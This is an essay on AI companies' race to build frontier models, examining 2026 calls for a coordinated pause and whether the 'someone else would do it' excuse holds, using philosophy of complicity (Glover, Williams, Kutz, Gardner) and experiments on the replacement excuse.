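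Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies in the situation it most fears, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first does not apply because the companies are close, and the second does not apply because one is careless, even if all the others have excellent safeguards. A careful company that keeps its precautions secret also rules out the second commitment, because Anthropic then lacks the strong evidence it needs.

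Suppose every leading company adopted Anthropic's wording. Two careful companies that were equally advanced, but could not see each other's internal work, would both be free to go ahead while they waited for evidence, even though each would have preferred that both hold back. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It hopes to avoid "an inadvertent 'race to the bottom'" by having developers demonstrate their safety efforts in ways others can check, and it intends to do so itself.

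The requirement for "strong evidence" about every competitor is also hard to meet. With the payoffs in the assurance game, a company that is 75 percent sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, but 75 percent would hardly count as strong evidence. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it says in its policy that it would strongly consider doing so. But its rivals cannot rely on that, so it does little to make them more confident that Anthropic will hold back.

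### The calls for a common pace

In 2026 the leading companies began to say that they would rather slow down together. Axios reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI endorsed a similar option within days, and the head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that every offer depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

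The following month, employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that lists 1,171 signatories and asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories included the chief scientists of two direct rivals, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

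According to the statement, each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, which is the reason companies usually give for not acting alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved, and nothing in the statement prevents them from doing so.

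In September, Anthropic's chief executive went beyond asking for tools and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, backed him the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

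Amodei followed this in November with principles for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A law of this kind changes the payoffs, but only for the companies it can be enforced against. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than two points for going ahead would make holding back the better choice for each company whatever its rival did, so neither would have to trust the other.

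### Whether the rivals want the same thing

All of these proposals assume that the companies would be better off slowing down together. Anthropic's policy makes the same assumption when it attributes the 2026 rewrite to a "collective action problem". Everyone in such a problem would gain if all cooperated, under the definition that Askell and colleagues use. Karnofsky does not think the race is a coordination problem, and says that the prisoner's dilemma does not fit it.

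His reason is that some companies close to the front would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. That doesn't show that there is no coordination problem, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company also sees the other's pause as an opportunity. He would also need to show that some rivals would rather have everyone race than have everyone hold back. A company in third place might well prefer a race, since a pause for all would leave it in third place. Only a law or some other outside pressure could get such a company to stop, however much it trusted its rivals.

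If Anthropic's policy is right, a company that cites its rivals should first have offered them terms, because they may be waiting for the same assurance. If Karnofsky is right about even one capable rival, the offer may fail, but it would still reveal which company refused.

Public support from Altman and Musk is weak evidence for the policy's view. In both games, even a company that plans to go ahead does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to praise restraint. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. OpenAI had stopped some of its training in August, before Altman endorsed Amodei's call, and it stopped more in late September. Musk's company xAI received an F in the July index, which found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

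The Trump administration was not persuaded. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off approach to AI, replied to Amodei in September that the companies were the frontier and should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Sacks was right that no law stops a company from slowing down by itself, but that does not refute the companies' argument for a common rule, which is that slowing down alone achieves little.

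Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader ahead, and small companies have more trouble covering the cost of risk assessments than large ones do. But the proposed wait would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a rule that benefits a company can also protect the public. The charge would be more convincing if Sacks identified a requirement that burdens smaller rivals without reducing risk. Lawmakers could then remove that requirement and keep the others.

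Competition law makes it harder for the companies to agree on a pace. It exists to stop competitors from colluding against their customers, and as Askell and colleagues observe, the public often benefits when companies fail to cooperate. A price war, for example, hurts the companies in it but helps their customers. An agreement among AI companies to release better models more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing, and examines how US policy could allow it. According to Saunders, Congress had by mid-September already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but House leaders scheduled a vote that week on a bill about electricity costs instead.

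This obstacle may explain why companies have not agreed on a common schedule, but it does not explain why a company would abandon a promise it made alone, since keeping that promise requires no agreement with a competitor.

Agreements within an industry also tend to work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare American programs in the nuclear power and chemical industries. Observers generally rate the nuclear industry's program of inspections and shared practices as more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitors it and can impose real penalties.

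No American regulator has that power over developers in China, and Axios reported that US companies and policymakers fear losing the frontier to them. The size of this problem depends on the length of the delays. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the lag of four months or more that researchers have measured for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Three such waits in one year would total six to nine months, enough to erase most or all of the lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

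## Whether it excuses an act that someone else would have done it

If a company shows that its rivals would take the same risky step whatever it did, and that holding back would leave the expected harm unchanged, it has established the first two premises of the replacement argument. It still needs the moral premise that an act is permissible if it adds no harm. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before the energy company went bankrupt in 2001, rejected this defense of his own conduct. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote the remark in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, a study of how people use the excuse.

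### Glover on acts that make no difference

The best-known treatment of the argument is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). It starts with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he does not. The same argument would excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone is always willing to do those jobs, but few people would excuse a torturer because another man had applied for the post. Still, Glover thought the argument was very hard to answer for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes.

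Glover first deals with a weaker argument, that one person's act makes only a tiny difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 villagers are each eating a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits feel uneasy about stealing, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for that villager to notice. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if nobody can feel that fraction. By this "principle of divisibility", each bandit is still responsible for stealing a whole lunch.

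The principle does not rebut the weapons scientist's excuse, because the research would go ahead at the same pace without him, whereas a bean stays in the bowl if a bandit leaves it there.

People often reply to the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this reply, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons. Fully described, the scientist's act is taking a job that an equally qualified person would take if he refused. If everyone took such jobs in exactly those circumstances, the amount of weapons research would stay the same. Ignoring the circumstances can also be dangerous, because a country that asked only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and not survive. AI companies make a similar argument against pausing alone.

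Glover also doubts the appeal to fairness. When someone stops helping to push a car up a hill, the others can fairly complain because they have to push harder, but staying at home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, points out that people who care about fairness may think it wrong to shirk even when nobody else has to do more. AI companies do not need to settle that dispute, because restraint among competitors is like pushing the car. When one company goes ahead, those still holding back lose customers to it, so their restraint costs them more.

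What often defeats the scientist's argument, in Glover's view, is its side effects. "Someone else will do it" covers only the weapons work, and the scientist's decision has other results:

- If he refuses, he can look for more useful research. The person who takes the weapons job instead might not have chosen other work with any thought for its usefulness.
- If he accepts, he lends the work some respectability among colleagues who value his opinion. A refusal on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science, and lets him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.
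- If he accepts while disapproving, he may grow used to deceit in one part of his life and find it hard to keep out of the rest.

Glover gives special attention to spirals, in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Nobody can say exactly when a spiral starts or how fast it will run, but a consequentialist has to count the risk of one. For AI companies, the most important effect of this kind is how rivals react.

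Side effects do not always settle the matter. Glover imagines a scientist whom nobody listens to, who has a large family to support and little chance of other work, and concedes that taking the job might be better on balance. But someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could change a great deal by refusing. A leading AI company is much more like Russell. Competitors, employees and legislators all read what it publishes, so it can seldom claim that its decision has no side effects.

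When the side effects are too small to matter, Glover accepts the argument. He considers a stricter view, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the novelist's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. On this view, my own part in an outcome matters as well as the outcome itself. Glover objects that people who keep their own hands clean often leave others worse off. He thinks we confuse admiring people with approving of what they do. A person who cannot bring himself to kill has a fine quality, but may still choose wrongly because of it.

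His last conclusion is that where the argument does succeed, it may sometimes be better not to say so publicly, because other people would misuse it. A company with a published safety framework does not have that option. If it relies on the argument, rivals can copy its reasoning, and it has to count that as another side effect.

### The chemist who could keep a worse one out

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children. His wife works to support the family, which is hard on the children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no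 scruples and would pursue the research more enthusiastically.

For a consequentialist, it seems easy to conclude that George should accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. His case is the closest match in philosophy to the claim that a careful company should stay in the race to keep a careless one from leading it.

Politicians have used both versions of the excuse to defend arms sales. Tony Blair used the futility version in 2002, when he was Britain's prime minister, arguing that if the country closed its defense industry, someone else would supply the same arms (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*). In 2016 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, defended sales to Saudi Arabia by telling Parliament that other Western countries would take Britain's place with less respect for humanitarian law.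 Falk and colleagues call this a refined form of the argument, but suspect that such claims are often mere excuses. Johnson's claim can at least be checked by asking which countries would step in and comparing their export rules.

Williams thought many people would doubt that taking the job could be right for George. He attributed this doubt to the idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. A consequentialist holds George equally responsible for the research he does and for the research another chemist does because George refused. George's convictions then count for no more than anyone else's plans, and he has to drop them whenever other people's behavior means that acting against them would produce better results. Williams argued that this requirement cuts a person off from the convictions his actions come from, and so attacks his integrity.

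Glover replies to Williams using another of Williams's examples, in which a traveler named Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners from a firing squad by shooting the other one himself. Williams allows that Jim may be right to shoot, but denies that this is obvious. Glover answers that people can set aside a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone who feels revulsion at animal experiments may consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that the revulsion was excessive. Moral feelings are also hard to distinguish from other feelings. For example, an atheist brought up to attend church may still feel guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday. Glover adds that the stricter view depends on the disputed doctrine that causing a harm is worse than knowingly letting it happen.

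These replies are stronger against Jim's refusal than against George's. If Jim refuses, 19 more people die in front of him that day, whereas George's refusal means that a research program runs somewhat faster, with effects nobody can trace. George would also have to do the work for years, and Glover himself warned about that kind of arrangement. He describes a scientist who takes a weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired, and doubts that anyone can keep up such a pretense without it spreading. A careful company in the race has a similar problem, because the pressures that made it enter continue after it joins.

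George's laboratory also has only one post, so by taking it he keeps the other chemist out. But a careful company cannot keep a careless rival's model off the market by releasing its own, and the release may only slightly reduce how much people use the rival's model.

### Whether a company has integrity

Williams's argument depends on George being a person whose convictions are central to who he is. A company can replace its leaders, its staff and its stated purpose and remain the same company in law, so the argument does not support a company that says it, too, has convictions it cannot give up just because a competitor has none. Whether or not Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was justified, the company did not suffer the inner loss that Williams feared for George.

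A company still has a good reason to be consistent. Its purpose can guide its decisions for years, and people join it, invest in it and trust it because of that. If it abandons the purpose whenever a rival behaves badly, their trust was misplaced. But this reason rests on what the company owes those people, much as the reason to keep a promise does, and it does not give the company a conscience of its own to protect.

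Integrity would be an awkward defense for a careful company in any case. George opposes weapons research itself, whereas a company like Anthropic wants to build advanced AI and objects only to building it carelessly. An appeal to its deepest convictions could therefore support going ahead as easily as holding back.

The people who work at an AI company do have integrity in Williams's sense. A researcher who thinks a release is wrong can refuse to work on it, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project, even if the company has a reasonable case for going ahead. An executive cannot answer the researcher by pointing out that somebody else will do the job.

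### A replaceable act and a small one

*My Emissions Make No Difference* (Sandberg 2011) uses two ways of traveling to distinguish two senses in which an act can "make no difference." Driving to work adds about 8.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere for each gallon of gasoline, but the world emits roughly 28 billion tons a year, and nobody could detect the effect of the driver's share. A passenger on a scheduled flight from Stockholm to Paris adds nothing if the plane would have flown anyway with someone else in the seat. Websites that attribute 250 kilograms to each passenger for the round trip get that figure by dividing the plane's emissions by the number of people on board.

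An example that Sandberg takes from the philosophers Donald Regan and Derek Parfit shows what is wrong with dividing in this way. Floodwater is rising around 100 trapped miners, and four rescuers can save them all. I can be one of the four, or I can go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth rescuer will take my place. If I help the miners and all five rescuers present share the credit equally, I can claim 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the ten other people then die needlessly, because the miners would have been saved without me. Being replaceable plainly matters when we decide where to do good, so it is hard to insist that it never matters when we judge a harm.

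If a company argues that its release adds no harm because a rival would soon have released a similar model, it can claim only the benefits that the rival's model would not have provided.

The literature on small contributions is much larger than the literature on replaceable ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each turn a dial up by one notch. No single notch changes how the victim feels, but together they cause agony. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what makes an act part of that set. A torturer can reply that his notch made no difference to the pain and so did not help cause it. Parfit proposed tests for who belongs to the group, but later admitted that they left out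 the people he wanted to include.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan tried to show that such acts do make a difference, or at least might. In *Do I Make a Difference?* Kagan (2011) considers someone buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 more birds, which works out at one bird on average. More generally, suppose that n people act, that one of them, nobody knows which, triggers a harm of size B, and that their acts also do some good, g, in equal shares. The expected value of each act is then

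g/n − B/n,

which is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good.

Kagan holds that this argument applies even to the torturers who each turn the dial by one notch. The victim reports no pain at the start and terrible pain at the end, so his answer must change at some notch, and each torturer risks being the one who turns the dial to it.

Critics doubt that expected value settles these cases. Nefsky, whose survey of the problem is discussed in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), objects that each act has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very small one. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan and others who share his view. Supply chains contain buffers, such as the stock that shops throw away. A shopper who knows this can be confident that one purchase is far from the point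 at which anyone orders more, so the chance that it makes a difference may be much lower than 1 in 25.

### When the group is a handful of companies

Most of these difficulties disappear when there are only a few large companies. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, the harm would be perceptible, and a leading developer's release is not like a single purchase that the supply chain absorbs. The remaining difficulty is that someone else would have done the same thing, and on this Kagan agrees with Glover. Suppose I know for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The butcher will order two crates whether or not I buy one too, so a consequentialist can object only to any encouragement I give to others. Even the buyer of the 50th chicken, who triggered the second order, can truthfully say that the next customer would have triggered it instead.

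The excuse therefore depends on knowing what others will do. Companies seldom know this with certainty, and when the possible harm is very large, even a little doubt makes the excuse much weaker. Suppose a company's model has a 2 percent chance of leading to an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a rival's model would serve the same attackers equally well. If the company is 90 percent sure that the rival will release its model, releasing its own still adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, or 20 expected deaths. If it is 99 percent sure, releasing still adds two expected deaths.

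The excuse can also be true of every company at once, for example when five have equally dangerous models on the market and attackers need only one. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) identifies cases like this as the real problem for consequentialists, because each person follows the theory correctly and the group does worse by the theory's own standards. If a buffer is so large that even many shoppers together could not breach it, the group has no more reason to act than the individual does, so there is no conflict between the two to explain. The five companies' case does involve a conflict, because the danger would be gone if they all withdrew their models.

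Parfit's idea about groups works better here than it does for the dial-turners. In his simplest case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter alone makes a difference, but together they do, and it is clear who belongs to the group. It is also clear when the group is five named companies. The idea does not cover a rival that was merely ready to act. If one company releases a dangerous model and the rival never does, the first company caused the harm alone.

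Belonging to the group still does not tell a company what to do if the other four will not change course. Nefsky argues that neither fairness nor participation explains why I should do something unless my act could play a significant part in bringing about a better outcome. A torturer among a thousand may have no answer to this, but a company among five usually does, because its restraint can make it easier for the others to stop and it can offer them terms. If the others' behavior is fixed, her challenge stands, and the case for holding back has to rest on something other than the outcome.

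Budolfson's *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility* defends the view that nobody has to make a sacrifice that would be futile. He imagines an asteroid that will destroy the world unless everyone gathers in Kansas and fires a ray gun at it. On his view, if hardly anyone is going, you may stay at home with your family, even if each extra person would delay the end of the world by a thousandth of a second.

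But Budolfson limits the principle to cases where no strong reason based on welfare or rights supports the burdensome act. You may not steal a person's property even if a thief will take it anyway, or join in an assault even if one more attacker would leave the victim no worse off. He also declines to extend the principle to pollution that tangibly harms others. These limits are a serious obstacle to premise 3 as it stands, since theft and assault can be wrong even when they add nothing to the victim's loss.

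It is less clear that releasing a risky model violates anyone's rights. Drivers and airlines impose risks on strangers every day, and an attack requires an attacker who makes his own decision. The size of the risk and who gains from it both matter. A company that exposes the public to a substantial chance of mass death for the sake of its market position is closer to the extra attacker than to the person who skips the trip to Kansas. A company has a much better case if its release adds a very small risk and helps many of the people it exposes.

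Budolfson thinks it is generally acceptable to refuse to cooperate when no one else does, but often wrong to refuse when most others are cooperating. Companies tend to leave out this condition. A company that argues its restraint would be futile therefore has to check whether that is still true whenever its rivals show that they are willing to stop.

### How people use the excuse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how readily people act on this reasoning by offering them a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, they first showed participants a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent let the mouse die. In a market where several buyers and sellers bargained over such deals, the figure was about 76 percent.

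Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result of the 2013 experiment, which Falk and Szech had attributed to the market. They pointed out, however, that people in the market had made the decision repeatedly while the others had made it only once. When both groups repeated it, the difference between them disappeared. The 2013 experiment is therefore poor evidence that competition itself corrupts people.

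Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly in a later experiment by varying whether participants were pivotal, meaning that their own choice decided the outcome. The 252 participants were mostly students. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 percent took the €10. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without talking. Anyone who chose the money received it, and if even one person chose it, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took the money, and every mouse died.

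The difference of 12.6 percentage points may understate the effect, because people in the groups risked eight mice instead of one. Using a model of the participants' choices, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 percent would have killed eight mice if they had decided alone.

Participants who thought their choice was unlikely to change the outcome were much more likely to take the money. They gave their estimates just after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. But observers with nothing at stake made very similar estimates in a second experiment, which asked people to choose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer. When participants in that experiment chose one after another, hardly anyone gave to the charity after learning that an earlier person had taken the money.

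Most people in the mouse groups overestimated how much their choice mattered. About a quarter put the chance that their choice would decide the outcome above 35 percent. Given how often people took the money, the chance that all seven others would refuse it was about 0.2 percent (0.414⁷). People who told themselves that the mice would die anyway were almost always right, and better information would probably have led more participants to take the money.

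They were right only because so many others reasoned the same way. Falk and colleagues estimated that, counting how much participants minded the deaths, the average person in a group ended up with the equivalent of a €65 loss, compared with no loss if everyone had refused. The figure depends on their model, but it illustrates how people can each use the excuse correctly and still produce a result most of them dislike.

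Some people look for this excuse. In an earlier version of the work, Falk and Szech (2016) let each participant choose the probability that a mouse would die, and paid them in proportion to it. More than 30 percent chose an intermediate probability, which left the outcome partly to chance. Their slow responses and signs of remorse suggested that most of them felt torn. A company that wants to go ahead may likewise find it comforting to believe that the matter is out of its hands, which is a reason to ask for its evidence about rivals.

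None of this shows whether taking the money was wrong. Much depends on what one compares the act with. The laboratory had no use for the mice and would have killed them all without the experiment, though the participants learned this only afterward. Nobody therefore left any mouse worse off than if there had been no experiment, but each person who decided alone and took the money shortened a mouse's life by about two years compared with refusing. A company that measures its marginal risk faces the same choice of comparison, and the number of people who accept one answer does not show that it is correct.

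*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an early account of a series of experiments on the "replacement excuse", reports that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The version published under the same title (Bartling and Özdemir 2023) is more cautious, and describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect. If the same holds for executives, a widely shared norm against releasing dangerous models without safeguards would make "someone else will" harder to accept within a company. Each company that drops its own rule weakens that norm, including for rivals that had not yet thought of using the excuse.

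## Complicity in harm that several companies bring about

A getaway driver takes part in a bank robbery even if the gang would have robbed the bank without him. He cannot clear himself by showing that the bank would have lost the same money anyway. An AI company that adds little or nothing to the total harm may be in a similar position.

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. An accomplice helps or encourages the principal, who commits the wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are joint principals. Chiara Lepora, who worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin explain the difference in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book. Each joint principal is fully responsible for the outcome, while an accomplice is responsible only for a secondary contribution, which may be large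 or small.

### Whose wrong it is

If someone uses a company's model to prepare an attack, the attacker is the principal wrongdoer. The company is at most an accomplice, because it neither planned nor wanted the attack. For Lepora and Goodin, knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the contributor did not want it to happen. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies a similar standard to developers of civilian AI that others are likely to use in conflict. Under that standard, developers must address the outcomes they could reasonably foresee, and they can reduce or eliminate their responsibility by taking technically feasible steps. A company that drops a safeguard is no longer taking one of those steps.

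A company can also be complicit in a rival's recklessness, for example if it weakens its safety policy and the rival's managers cite this to argue for weakening their own. The fact that both companies weakened their policies does not by itself prove that this happened. Merely selling a competing product does not make a company complicit in its rival's conduct.

A company is always a principal, however, in its own recklessness. If it releases a model without adequate safeguards and so exposes the public to serious danger, it does wrong even if nobody else does. Executives who describe the danger as an industry-wide problem can make their own decision sound like a small part of someone else's.

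The race itself is the hardest case. If the leading companies are acting together, each is a joint principal and is responsible for the whole race. If they are only acting at the same time, each is responsible for its own conduct and for whatever it encourages the others to do.

### Kutz on taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives the strongest reason to think that taking part in a collective harm is enough for complicity. *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (Kutz 2000) starts from the puzzle that if people answer only for the effects they produce, and no individual makes a difference to what a large group does, then nobody answers for it. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes took part, and the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed at home.

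Kutz holds the crews accountable anyway, because each intended to do its part in the raid. Under his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make". A crew member can be accountable in this way without deserving the same blame as the commanders. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, lists regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny among the things a participant owes.

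A participant also does not have to like the group's aims. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may be skeptical of the company's aims, but Kutz counts him as a participant because he keeps working with it. In another example, Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Saying that she only works in the lab does not excuse her, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

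These examples fit the staff of an AI company well. Employees share an enterprise, so an engineer who helps to release a model without its promised safeguards cannot excuse this by saying that a colleague would have done the same work.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz doubts that Miriam could sincerely keep her research separate from its purpose, but some people are very good at rationalizing. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the organization's aims and rules. For example, a safety researcher who says her role is to prevent dangerous releases would need to work at a company where her findings can stop one.

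### Whether rivals share an enterprise

Kutz's principle is much harder to apply across companies. In *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of the same book, he contrasts the Dresden crews with polluters, who each add to the damage without intending to take part in a collective act. The usual basis for the principle is therefore missing. Competing AI companies likewise have no common plan, and each would be pleased if the others gave up.

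Competitors can still take part in a shared enterprise. In the American case *Bierczynski v. Rogers*, two drivers raced on a public highway and one of them hit a third car. The court held the other racer, Bierczynski, liable too, although his car had not touched it. LexPlug's *Bierczynski v. Rogers* explains that the court treated the racers as acting in concert because each had induced and encouraged the other's dangerous driving.

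An AI company could reply that a driver cannot race alone, whereas it would build its models even if it had no rivals. That is a good reason to deny that the companies share the enterprise of building AI. The reply is weaker when applied to the speed at which they build it, because companies cite their rivals as the reason they cannot slow down. But hurrying because a rival is hurrying is not the same as intending to do one's part in a joint project. The better view is that the leading companies do not share an enterprise in Kutz's sense but can still push each other into recklessness, which is part of why the court held both drivers liable. If two companies agreed to drop a safeguard together, they would be joint principals.

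Kutz's principle usually does not apply to rivals, so it usually does not answer the replacement argument, which is about what rivals will do. Where the principle does apply, it seems to be the most direct answer, because under it a company can be complicit in a harm even if its participation makes no difference.

This leaves a gap. Fishing fleets destroyed the cod stock off Newfoundland without any common plan, and the stock would have collapsed even with one trawler fewer. If people are responsible only for what they do as part of a joint project and for the difference they make alone, no trawler owner is responsible for the collapse.

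In *Whose Fault Is It?*, Brölde, Persson and colleagues (2023) try to close the gap by broadening causal contribution to include "causation as production". Roughly, an act contributes if it was part of the process that produced the harm, even if something else would have produced the harm without it. On this view, a company contributed to an attack if the attacker used its model, even if a rival's would have served him equally well, but not if he never opened its model. The test works better for judging a past attack than for deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows in advance which model an attacker will choose.

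### Gardner on causes and reasons

The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed with Kutz about what complicity requires. He argued that an accomplice must make a causal contribution by affecting what the principal does. This seems to favor the replacement argument, since a company that changes nothing would not be complicit.

Gardner rejected that inference, arguing that a contribution does not have to be necessary. If a burglar uses tools that someone lent him, the lender has helped with the burglary, even if the burglar could have got in without them. Gardner made a similar point about the arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. By selling, the dealer makes his own deals and prevents similar deals by his competitors. The deals he prevents do not cancel out the deals he makes, because he is responsible for his own deals in a way that he is not responsible for theirs.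 He can offer the prevented deals as a justification only if he sold arms in order to prevent them, and arms dealers rarely have that motive.

On this view, a company that says holding back would be futile has offered no justification, because it does not claim to be preventing anything worse. A company that says a less careful rival would otherwise lead has offered the right kind of justification, but it must also have acted for that reason. If it weakened a safeguard to win back customers, and would have done so even if its rival had been just as careful, it is using the rival's carelessness as an excuse after the fact.

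Some readers will think that Gardner gave too much weight to motives, which are hard to prove. If a release keeps a more dangerous model off the market, the public is safer whatever the executives were thinking. That is a good reason to call the release beneficial, but it does not show that the company may take credit for a benefit it never tried to bring about.

Kutz replied to Gardner with the case of Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men talking about robbing a liquor store and decided to stand watch outside without telling them. The burglary was over by the time he arrived. Kutz argues that if it had still been going on, Larkin would have been an accomplice even if no police had come and his presence had changed nothing. In Kutz's view, a helper is an accomplice if the help could have made a difference and the helper meant it as help.

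The disagreement matters when a respected company publishes its reasons for weakening a policy, and a rival that had already decided to do the same cites them. Gardner would ask whether the publication affected the rival, and Kutz would ask whether the company meant to encourage it. A company explaining its own decision usually does not mean to encourage others, so on these facts neither philosopher gives much support to calling the company an accomplice.

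### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree, which makes their account more useful for comparing companies. They combine four factors in a formula, which Reagle writes out in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A company might run a leading model behind a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons but also turns away some legitimate scientists. If a rival then releases a comparable model with no filter and customers start to leave, the company might switch its own filter off. Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what the person could reasonably have expected at the time, so the company's blame would not depend on whether anyone later carried out an attack.

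**Badness** is how bad the wrong is that the company may be contributing to, which here is mass killing. It doesn't depend on how guilty the attacker is. In an example Lepora and Goodin discuss, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman, and Jim does so. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, an attacker's madness would excuse the attacker but wouldn't make the company any less to blame.

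**Responsibility.** The company must have acted voluntarily, and it must have known, or could and should have found out, that it was contributing to something wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but scores zero for responsibility, which makes the result of the whole formula zero. Losing customers is much weaker pressure than a gun, and the delays to Mythos and Astra suggest that a leading company can withstand it for a while. A company close to bankruptcy has less freedom, which lowers its score, but it can still choose to leave the market.

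The company can hardly plead ignorance either, since it built the filter to address a danger it knew about. Even if it had stopped testing, ignorance would be no excuse, because it could and should have found out.

Many people in the industry also know of a more general danger. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. These estimates are evidence that companies know the race is dangerous, but they do not show that a company knew what would follow from removing one filter.

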